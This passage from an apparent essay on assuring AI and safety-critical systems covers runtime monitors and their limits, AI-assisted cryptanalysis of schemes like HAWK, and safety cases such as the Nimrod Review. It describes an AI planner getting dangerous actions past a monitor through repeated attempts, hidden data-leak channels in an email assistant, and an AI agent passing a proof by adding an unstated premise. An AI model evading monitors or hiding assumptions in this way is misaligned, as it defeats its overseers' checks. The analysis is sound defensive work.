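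Testers can cover a camera's lens or add noise to the image instead of waiting for the camera to fail. Suppose the monitor catches all 3,000 of 3,000 staged failures. With 95 percent confidence, it misses at most 0.1 percent of failures of those kinds. If the camera assumption fails on 2 percent of trips, an undetected failure then occurs on at most 0.002 percent of trips. Establishing that limit by sampling ordinary trips would take about 150,000 of them. As with injected faults, staging failures requires fewer trials because it tests the rare case directly, but it depends on staging the right failures. Even a perfect monitor would not prevent the network's ordinary mistakes. In Herd and colleagues' example, the network missed 2 percent of construction signs.

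### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor can check a premise only through what it observes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes that designers state which variables a monitor can observe, how much history it must keep and under what conditions it can soundly detect a violation. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any such monitor can achieve.

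Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let $\alpha$ be the largest acceptable chance that the monitor allows the dangerous action, and $\beta$ the largest acceptable chance that it refuses the safe one. The number $\delta$ measures how far the monitor's observations differ between the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. The chance that the monitor allows the action can differ between the situations by at most $\delta$, so $1-\beta$ is at most $\alpha+\delta$, or:

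$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If a safe situation and a dangerous one look identical to a monitor, and the monitor may allow the dangerous action only 1 percent of the time, it must refuse the safe one at least 99 percent of the time. For example, a monitor for the email assistant that reads only labels can't distinguish a public brochure from a tax return wrongly labeled "public", so it can't stop the tax return without also stopping the brochure. Letting the monitor read the contents would help, but designers would then need evidence that it judges the contents correctly.

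A monitor's small error rate can add up to a large risk over repeated attempts. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that tests each proposed action and wrongly allows 5 percent of dangerous ones. If the errors are independent and an AI planner keeps proposing different dangerous actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent within ten attempts and 92 percent within 50. They propose that the monitor instead work out the whole set of permitted actions without relying on the planner's proposals. If designers limit the chance that this set contains any dangerous action, that limit holds however many attempts the planner makes. But the guarantee also assumes that the planner has no other way to control the machine, which designers still have to verify.

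For self-driving cars, the hardest premises to monitor concern perception. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough room to brake, but it needs the positions of pedestrians to do so. Those positions usually come from machine learning, and the software has no independent data about the road to check them against.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified the victim as a vehicle, then as "other", and kept changing the classification until 1.2 seconds before impact. It never established the victim's path. A monitor that waited for a stable classification would have reacted too late. One that responded to the first change, 5.2 seconds before impact, might have left time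 to brake, but it would also have stopped the car for harmless objects that were hard to classify.

A monitor that detects private data in outgoing traffic only after it has been sent may prevent further leaks, but it can't undo the first one. To prevent the first leak, it has to block the data before it leaves, which it can do only on channels the designers know about.

No sensor can observe what a user wants. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that even checking proofs while a system runs does not supply a legitimate specification.

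When designers cannot monitor a premise, they can sometimes change the task so that they no longer need it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track instead of a shared road. The bus then doesn't need sophisticated AI perception to avoid cars and pedestrians. Its safety depends instead on a fence keeping them off the track, and an inspector can check the fence by walking along it.

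## What cryptography shows about relying on a few assumptions

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. It depends on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any attacker to solve, known as hardness assumptions. These can't be checked by inspection, and nobody has proved the ones in use. For decades cryptographers have worked out what follows from them and tried to refute them, so the field has long experience of concentrating uncertainty in a few assumptions.

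### Turning an attack into a solution

Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979 is a simple example. A user picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product $N$. Anyone can then send the user a message, written as a number $m$ below $N$, by squaring $m$ and sending the remainder after division by $N$. The user, who knows the primes, can calculate the four numbers whose squares leave this remainder, one of which is $m$.

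Suppose an attacker has a program that finds such square roots without the primes. The attacker can then use it to factor $N$:

1. Pick a random number $x$ and calculate the remainder of $x^2$.
2. Give the remainder to the program, which returns a number $y$ whose square leaves the same remainder.
3. If $y$ is neither $x$ nor $N - x$, calculate the greatest common divisor of $x - y$ and $N$, which is one of the primes.

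This works because $N$ divides $x^2 - y^2 = (x-y)(x+y)$ without dividing either bracket. For example, if $N = 77$ and $x = 10$, then $x^2 = 100$, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the program returns 32, its difference from 10 is 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11. The program receives only 23, so its output doesn't depend on which root the attacker started from, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is below one in a million.

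A security reduction shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a hard problem, so if nobody can solve the problem, nobody can break the scheme. In *Another Look at Provable Security*, Menezes, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) divide a security proof into a definition of what the attacker can do and wants to achieve, a statement of the assumptions, and the reduction itself.

Rabin's scheme also shows why the definition matters. The reduction covers only attackers who see nothing but public information. If attackers can get the user's computer to decrypt numbers they choose and show them the results, the computer acts as the program that finds square roots. The attackers can then follow the same three steps to factor $N$ and read everything.

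### Which assumptions people can refute

Most public-key schemes depend either on factoring or the related discrete logarithm problem, or on problems about error-correcting codes or lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some assumptions in use are much less familiar. In *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, Koblitz and Menezes (2010) warn newcomers to expect a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems" instead of a small set of natural, well-studied ones.

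In 2003 Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, proposed classifying assumptions by how hard it would be to expose a false one through a public challenge. Suppose an assumption is that no attacker of limited means succeeds with probability above $\varepsilon$. The classes differ in how much work it takes to judge an entry:

- For an efficiently falsifiable assumption, the work grows only with the number of digits in $1/\varepsilon$.
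- For a falsifiable assumption, it can grow with $1/\varepsilon$ itself.
- For a somewhat falsifiable assumption, it can also grow with the running time of the attack, because the judges may have to run the attack themselves.

The difference between the first two classes can be large. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, $1/\varepsilon$ is a billion but has only about 30 binary digits. Factoring makes an excellent challenge because the organisers publish a number and anyone can check a winning answer with one multiplication.

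Some assumptions fit none of the classes. One is that anyone who produces a certain pair of numbers must "know" the exponent that connects them. To refute it, someone would have to show that a program produces such pairs but that no method can extract the exponent from it, which no single answer to a challenge could show.

Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai later extended Naor's work and criticised assumptions that are hard to separate from the schemes that use them. In the extreme case, a designer proves that a new scheme is secure by assuming that it is. Less extreme cases can also mislead, because few people have a reason to study a problem that matters to only one scheme. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore want cryptographers to use assumptions that don't depend on particular constructions.

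### The quarrel over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that the theorem-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. They have since published many more critiques, mainly about reductions that guarantee very little, attacks that the definitions leave out, and mistakes in proofs.

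The RSA full-domain-hash signature scheme shows how little a reduction can guarantee. A signer uses a public hash function to turn a message into a number $h$ below $N$, then uses a secret key to find a number $s$ such that $s^e$ leaves the remainder $h$ when divided by $N$. Anyone can check the signature because $N$ and $e$ are public. The scheme assumes that nobody without the key can find such an $s$ when a random target $y$ takes the place of $h$.

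Suppose a forger can sign a new message after evaluating the hash function $q$ times. The proof treats the hash function as a table of random numbers and lets a solver of the problem fill in the table. The solver puts $y$ in one randomly chosen entry. For every other entry, the solver picks a signature $s$ first and enters the remainder of $s^e$, so it can supply that signature if the forger requests it. If the forger forges the message at the chosen entry, the forged signature is the solution for $y$. This happens with probability about $1/q$, so the solver may have to run the forger about $q$ times.

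If the problem takes $2^{128}$ steps and the forger evaluates the hash function $2^{60}$ times, the proof guarantees only that forging takes at least:

$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{60}} = 2^{68} \text{ steps}$$

A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years for $2^{128}$ steps, but only five minutes for $2^{68}$. For this proof to guarantee that an attack takes $2^{128}$ steps, the signer would need a problem that takes $2^{188}$ steps to solve. By common estimates, that means a key of about 7,500 bits instead of 3,000, and signing would take about 15 times as long.

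Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better proof for the same scheme, in which the loss depends on how many signatures the forger sees. If the forger sees a billion signatures, the proof guarantees that forging another takes roughly $2^{97}$ steps. Nobody knows an attack that exploits the remaining gap, so users generally choose the shorter key. They are then also assuming, without proof, that forging is about as hard as the underlying problem. In *Another Look at Tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2016) complain that leading researchers often fail to take such gaps seriously, even in protocols of practical importance.

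*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, by Koblitz and Menezes, discusses inadequate definitions, including one involving the padding that older versions of TLS added to fill out the last block of a message. Some servers responded differently to bad padding than to other errors. An attacker could recover each byte of an intercepted message in at most 256 guesses, without learning the key, by altering the message, sending it on and watching the response. Security proofs had treated all rejected messages alike, much as the proofs about Wi-Fi had left out the installation of the key.

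The best-known mistake in a security proof concerns OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published in 1994. Industry standards already included OAEP when Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof about seven years later. Other cryptographers soon proved that OAEP is secure with RSA, but their reduction was looser.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the claims of Koblitz and Menezes "utterly wrong" and attributed them to philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical research. Goldreich thought they were objecting to rigour itself. The paper opens by quoting an engineer, who says that people can build a cabin without foundations, but not a lasting building.

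These complaints are stronger as criticism of how people use proofs than as criticism of rigour itself. The loose reduction is a correct theorem with a weak conclusion, and Shoup could find the gap in the OAEP proof because the argument was written down. A buyer who reads "provably secure" and doesn't ask what attacker the theorem assumes or how much security the reduction loses will have more confidence than the theorem justifies.

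Recent evidence suggests that published cryptographic schemes still contain mistakes in how they build on their assumptions. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to generate and test possible attacks, which a researcher then reviewed. Eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to fix a person's choice before anyone sees it, but a commitment in this scheme could be opened to any message. Naskrecki locates each failure "one level above its supporting assumption", so an attacker did not have to solve the problem assumed to be hard. An auditor who examined only the assumptions would have missed all eight failures. The agents tested only selected targets, so the results don't show how often published schemes fail.

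### How SIKE fell

The US standards agency NIST is choosing public-key schemes that should resist quantum computers, because a large enough quantum computer could break schemes that depend on factoring or discrete logarithms. In SIKE, one of the candidates, users agreed on a key by taking secret routes between mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and an attacker had to find a route given its start and end. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying method in 2011.

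In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE also made each of the two users publish what their secret route did to certain points on the curve, so that both could finish their calculations. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. Their attack does not work without the extra points, so it did not break the more general problem of finding a route. The failed assumption was the one tailored to the scheme, as one would expect from Goldwasser and Kalai's criticism.

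Eleven years is a short record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a clean record, something that has survived 11 years has only a 27 percent chance of surviving another 30. The number of years is also a poor measure of how much effort went into trying to break the scheme. The relevant mathematics was in print before Jao and De Feo proposed the scheme, but few people knew both well. Eleven years of study by a small community may have included very few attempts that could have succeeded.

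Other candidates besides SIKE also turned out to be flawed. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on these standards, every evaluation round so far had removed at least one algorithm because of newly found flaws. This record is a good reason to review schemes publicly before adopting them, but also to have little confidence in any scheme that has only recently entered review.

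### What AI attacks reached in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had passed two rounds of NIST's review over two years. HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker tries to find the hidden transformation between two descriptions of the same lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack, but had not settled whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Claude Mythos Preview found a usable symmetry. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with some guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices.

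The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key in HAWK's smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) reports that a larger version, HAWK-512, has at most 108 bits of security instead of the intended 128. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's strength but remove much of its advantage over its rivals. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026).

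In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Green (2026) was particularly concerned that the attack only extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. SIKE had been broken in a similar way. In both cases, expert review had shown only that nobody had yet combined the right existing ideas.

Anthropic also reported an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for data encrypted with a shared key. No proof reduces the security of AES to the hardness of a simpler problem, so its users assume directly that it is hard to break. The attack works on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but still requires encrypting $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker. The assumption that full AES is hard to break therefore still stands.

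In November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices. The most prominent contains a quantum algorithm for problems that include some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, as The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) explains. These problems require an attacker to recover a secret from equations with small random errors. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards, are built on problems of this kind with a regular structure, which makes the standards more efficient.

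The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with problem size than any earlier method's. At the sizes people use, however, the algorithm is far worse than existing attacks, and even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, because the other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

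The attack on HAWK and the November quantum algorithm affected different kinds of assumption. Security theorems often describe how fast an attacker's work grows as keys get longer, but a user needs to know how much work it takes to break keys of a particular length. The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so the assumption about growth survived, but the proposed keys were too weak. The quantum algorithm refuted an assumption about growth for certain structured problems but did not weaken the actual keys. An auditor has to check which kind of assumption a guarantee relies on.

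Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods, but said NIST's new standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), Mozilla understands there has been a substantial advance, without quantum computers, against at least one widely used public-key system. In March 2027, Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve method, but Google has not linked this to the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't yet say which assumption failed, or by how much.

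### When the attackers speed up

The weaknesses were always there, as the two companies pointed out. Faster research does not make an assumption false, but it changes how much a long record of failed attacks is worth as a forecast. Suppose people have attacked an assumption for 50 years at a steady pace, and there is no other evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an 83 percent chance of surviving ten more years at that pace. If AI makes attack research ten times as fast, the next decade brings 100 years' worth of attacks, and the chance falls to:

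$$\frac{50}{50 + 100} \approx 33\%$$

If the assumption survives that decade, it will have withstood the equivalent of 150 years of research at the old pace, and its chance of surviving another decade of fast research is 60 percent. Faster attacks therefore lower confidence at first, but if the assumption survives them, they can restore confidence sooner than human effort would. The tenfold figure is invented, and AI may search in different places than people do, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. NIST's response is consistent with that direction. In a statement Johnson quotes, the agency calls it "both prudent and urgent" to reconsider how long the older schemes will remain adequate.

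An AI model's failure to find a weakness can also count as evidence, but only if the model would probably have found one that existed. Aumasson thinks the most significant result about AES may be that Mythos found no stronger attack. But in its first runs, the model tried only simple attacks and concluded that nothing easy was left to find. It made progress after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. If Anthropic had stopped before then, the failure to find an attack would have been almost no evidence of AES's strength.

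Cryptanalysis is unusually easy to delegate to AI because, as *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) explains, its goals are exact and running code can immediately confirm whether a candidate key decrypts a message. The attack on HAWK's smallest version was relatively easy to check because people could run it. Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Attacks that can't be run could accumulate faster than people can review them, unless their discoverers supply machine-checked proofs, as Anthropic did for the main statements of its lattice papers.

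Another difficulty is that someone who breaks one assumption can reduce trust in any other, as Wikström (2019) observes in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*. If they don't say which assumption they have broken, users have a reason to doubt several at once. When an assumption has a good public challenge, they could demonstrate the break by publishing a solution without revealing how they found it, but this would also tell attackers which assumption to attack.

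### A favourable case with a large cost

Few fields have assumptions as easy to scrutinize as cryptography's. A hardness assumption fits in a few lines and means the same thing everywhere. Anyone can try to refute it, and anyone who succeeds gains a reputation or access to other people's secrets. By contrast, the assumption that the email assistant's policy matches its user's wishes is vague and private, and no outsider will spend a career trying to refute it. Cryptography's record therefore supports concentrating uncertainty in a few assumptions mainly when they are precise enough to attack and many people want to attack them.

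When many systems rely on the same assumption, its failure also makes all of them insecure at once. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which introduces a test of how well AI models break ciphers, notes that one break may undo the security of past systems too. An attacker who has stored encrypted messages can read them once the assumption fails, and repairing the system later does not make those messages secret again.

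Suppose 100 systems each depend on a different assumption, and each assumption has a 1 percent chance of being false. If the assumptions are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one system fails, but practically no chance that they all do. If the systems instead share one assumption with a 1 percent chance of being false, there is a 1 percent chance that they all fail and a 99 percent chance that none do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Sharing an assumption reduces that number only if the extra scrutiny leads people to a better assumption, such as one with a 0.1 percent chance of being false. Even then, the remaining risk is that all the systems fail together, which may be harder to recover from than scattered failures.

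A hybrid scheme limits this risk by deriving a key from two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Like the email assistant's two enforcing programs, the schemes help most if they are unlikely to fail together, so they should depend on different mathematics. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of independent cryptographers, encourages such hybrids and recommends designing systems so that operators can replace a broken scheme quickly. The group also wants standards bodies to approve schemes with more diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

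## Whether people check the premises

A cryptographer can build a reputation by refuting someone else's assumption. Few people volunteer to check other kinds of premises, so it has to be somebody's job to check them and act on the result. Most of the evidence about how well this works comes from safety cases, the arguments for a system's safety that British regulators require in defence, nuclear power and rail. These arguments are usually informal, but like formal guarantees they depend on a list of items that people are supposed to examine.

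### The hazard that stayed open

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the causes for *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a safety case, which listed this hazard as H73. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up most of the case. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified"; H73 was both. But at the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

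The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so the combination that probably caused the fire had been in use for only about the last 15 of those years. A duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 had also been a warning.

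Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, so the accident is weak evidence against listing hazards. It does provide good evidence that people can list the right hazard and still do nothing about it. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave a false sense of security. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed.

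Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors looked at the process of producing safety cases rather than their substance. Witnesses had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector said auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. These inquiries followed accidents, so they cannot show how often safety cases prevent them.

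### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks safety cases invite this kind of failure. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the criticism as being that people arguing that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. Her testimony on offshore drilling, published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

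Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe procedures. In *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list about system safety, Leveson argues that engineers who follow a required procedure cannot choose which evidence the regulator sees. Leveson also doubts that the US government would pay for enough regulators able to judge whatever argument a company submits, and says that some of the American companies promoting safety cases hope to escape the rigorous hazard analysis they must now do.

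Les Chambers, an engineer on the same list, replied that every regulator depends on evidence from the developer, who can always be selective. A company can hold a required review and document it well without learning anything about its product. Chambers had written a safety case for equipment on an underground railway and, at the end of that three-year project, went through the hazard log and verified that every hazard had evidence of corrective action. The same exercise on the Nimrod would have revealed H73.

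Formal proof removes one opportunity for bias, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps regardless of what the developers want. But developers still choose the premises and decide how hard to test them, and the checker can't detect a poorly tested premise. For example, someone who expects the email assistant to be safe may stop looking for other channels after a day.

### Searching for defeaters

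In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern and propose a method to counter it. Its main tool is the defeater, a reason an argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is inadequate for the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

Both kinds of objection, undercutting and rebutting, were available for the Nimrod. Suppose the claim was that fuel would not reach the hot duct, and the evidence was 30 years of flying. The refuelling equipment was not fitted in the early years, so those years could not have tested it, which undercuts the evidence. The aircraft's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s partly rebut the claim itself.

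The method requires developers to search for defeaters systematically, record each one and then defeat it. They can do this in two ways:

- They can show by closer analysis that the doubt is mistaken.
- They can change the system or the argument so that the doubt no longer applies.

Developers can also write a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the email assistant, someone would have to argue as convincingly as possible that private data will leak. This gives at least one person a reason to look for the image request that carries text out of the inbox.

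Bloomfield and Rushby also repeat Rushby's advice to ask how well the evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one. They discuss a measure by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. If $a$ is the probability of the evidence when the claim is true, and $b$ is its probability when the claim is false, the measure is:

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

The measure is near 0 when the evidence is about as likely whether the claim is true or false, and it reaches 1 when the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false. Suppose engineers watch the email assistant's network traffic for two weeks and see nothing suspicious. They are certain to see nothing if there is no other channel, but they might still see nothing 95 percent of the time if there is one that only an attacker would use. The measure is then $0.05/1.95$, or about 0.03. If they instead hire attackers who would find an existing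 channel 80 percent of the time, and those attackers find none, the measure is $0.8/1.2$, or about 0.67. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough grades such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers.

Some doubts will remain. A developer may have good reason to think that a system will never meet more than two faults at once, but still be unable to rule out a third. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to assess such risks consciously and record the decision to accept them. They also want the evaluators to finish by writing a "sentencing statement" that explains how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether to deploy the system. QinetiQ would have found it hard to write such a statement without reading the reports.

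Requiring people to search for defeaters does not ensure that they search well. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, warn that the search can become superficial without a systematic process. They sorted published defeaters into seven categories that reviewers can use as a checklist. In one of their examples, the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for a flight fails if the battery monitor is uncalibrated. They had only six safety arguments to work from, because companies seldom publish theirs.

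AI can now suggest defeaters in bulk. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 that an AI system generated for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One defeater is that the collider's case relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses and assumes that its warnings always arrive in time. Human reviewers scored each part of a defeater from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable). Somebody still has to decide which defeaters are serious, and the few that matter could be hard to find in a long list of generic ones.

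### Reducing the case to one number

A manager with no time to read an assurance case may want a single figure for how much confidence it deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques for calculating one. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then looked for a similar case in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found such a case for nine techniques, and had no suitable worked example to start from for the other three.

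Six of the techniques let good evidence for some claims hide missing or contrary evidence. One test used an argument that engineers had dealt with all 21 hazards of a system, and the technique gave the evidence a sufficiency score of 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence about one hazard to strongly suggest that the hazard remained. The score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the technique.

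They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell to 0.079. An engineer could therefore make an unacceptable case acceptable by dividing the well-controlled hazards more finely.

One input to another technique was the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Reducing that confidence from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 90 to 86 percent. A manager who saw only the 86 percent would not know that the analyst thought the list was almost certainly incomplete.

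The first of these mistakes violates the rules of probability. "Engineers have dealt with all 21 hazards" cannot be more probable than "engineers have dealt with hazard 20". If the second statement has a probability of 10 percent, the first has a probability of at most 10 percent, however good the evidence about the other hazards. Adding up the doubts about the premises, as Suppes and Adams did, is consistent with this limit. But it requires a figure for each premise, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for such figures. The total is useful for deciding which premise to examine next, but it is dangerous to treat it as a reason not to examine any.

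The evidence for the twelve techniques was thin. Developers had run an experiment on one technique with 31 master's students and had surveyed 21 safety experts about another, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on any of the twelve to decide whether to deploy a critical system until strong, direct evidence shows that the results are trustworthy.

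### Whether a list helps reviewers

Defenders of formal guarantees assume that reviewers are more likely to notice a false premise if it is written down. No published controlled study seems to have tested this. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of safety cases in general "poor", and list the lack of controlled studies as one obstacle to improving it. The research they found consists mostly of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of successful projects. They stress that this does not show that safety cases are ineffective, and that most other safety methods have not been properly evaluated either.

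A simple experiment could test whether listing a system's assumptions helps reviewers find the false ones. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same system, with an explicit list of assumptions for only one group. The system should contain two false assumptions, one on the list and one missing from it, and researchers would count how many reviewers in each group found each. The list might draw attention to the first but also lead reviewers to stop before they find the second.

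Finding enough reviewers would be harder. If 40 percent of reviewers find a flaw without a list and 60 percent find it with one, researchers would need about 95 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is far more than the 31 students or the 21 experts. Having each person review several systems would reduce the number needed but take more of each person's time.

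### Cheaper proofs

Habli and colleagues point out that a safety case, whatever else it does, always uses money that could have gone to other safety work. The same is true of a proof. A team that spends a year proving its enforcing program correct has one less year for attacking the assistant or listing what could go wrong, which is why Hatfield-Dodds would put threat modelling first.

AI has weakened this objection by making proofs much cheaper. CryptoProver's bill, for example, was less than $500. At that price, a team can afford both a proof and attack testing. But if the email assistant's developers get their proof for almost nothing and keep the savings, the doubts about the policy, the labels and other channels remain unchanged.

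Nobody seems to have measured how people use the effort that formal proofs save. Ho and colleagues are an encouraging example, because their experts review each specification against the published standard. Cryspen's libcrux is discouraging because it contains unchecked proofs. Running a proof checker takes little human effort, so the work involved cannot fully explain why people leave checks undone.

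Automating proofs could also remove a benefit of writing them by hand. Smith observed that attempting a proof forces programmers to state their model and often exposes bugs. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, raises a similar question about AI and assurance cases: whether people produce good cases despite the struggle or because of it. Habli and colleagues likewise suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote the case. An engineer who spends a month failing to prove that the email assistant is safe may discover the image request. If an AI agent completes the proof overnight by adding a premise that the mail program loads no images, the engineer will learn of the problem only by reading the list of premises.

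### Making checks more likely, and better

People could check premises more often without checking them well. Suppose a premise becomes false at a random moment, reviewers check it at intervals of length $T$, and each check has an independent chance $d$ of revealing the problem. On average the next check comes after $T/2$, and reviewers miss the problem $(1-d)/d$ times before they find it. The average time for which the premise is false without anyone knowing is therefore:

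$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-d}{d} = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A careful yearly check that catches 90 percent of problems leaves a false premise undetected for about seven months on average, compared with well over two years for a cursory quarterly check that catches 10 percent. If the reviewers doing the cursory check repeat the same mistake each time, they may never find the problem.

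Developers can estimate $d$ by planting errors, such as false premises in a copy of the list or mislabeled test messages, and counting how many the reviewers find. The estimate will probably be too high, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Planted errors can also be used to test software. IronFleet's faulty tool would have accepted a false statement as verified, and its developers could have discovered this by regularly giving it one to check.

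Each premise also needs a named owner who knows the subject and has the authority to stop the system. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases instead of outsourcing them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. But naming an owner is not enough. The Nimrod project had a team leader, a safety manager and an independent adviser, and none of them caught hazard H73. It would have been harder to overlook if any open hazard had automatically grounded the aircraft.

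An expiry date works this way if something happens when the date passes. The email assistant could stop sending private data to any address its user had not confirmed in the past year. This would give users a reason to look at the list, though some would confirm every address without reading it. Some premises should also expire after particular events. If the Nimrod's safety case had required a new assessment of H73 after any duct failure, the 2004 rupture would have triggered one.

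Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each doubt about an assurance case. They drew 16 requirements for it from 46 papers. The record includes who raised the doubt, their expertise, the version of the system the doubt concerns, the remaining risk and what should prompt a new assessment. They warn that without such records developers can game audits and project false confidence. They have applied the record to two systems but have not yet studied whether it helps reviewers.

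For software, the simplest measure is to rerun every proof whenever anyone changes the code, the specification or the tools, and to block the release if a proof fails or the checker skips it. This would have exposed most of the errors that Symbolic Software found in libcrux's specifications and proofs. But rerunning proofs cannot reveal changes outside the software, such as a user changing accountants, so premises about the world need to be checked on a separate schedule.

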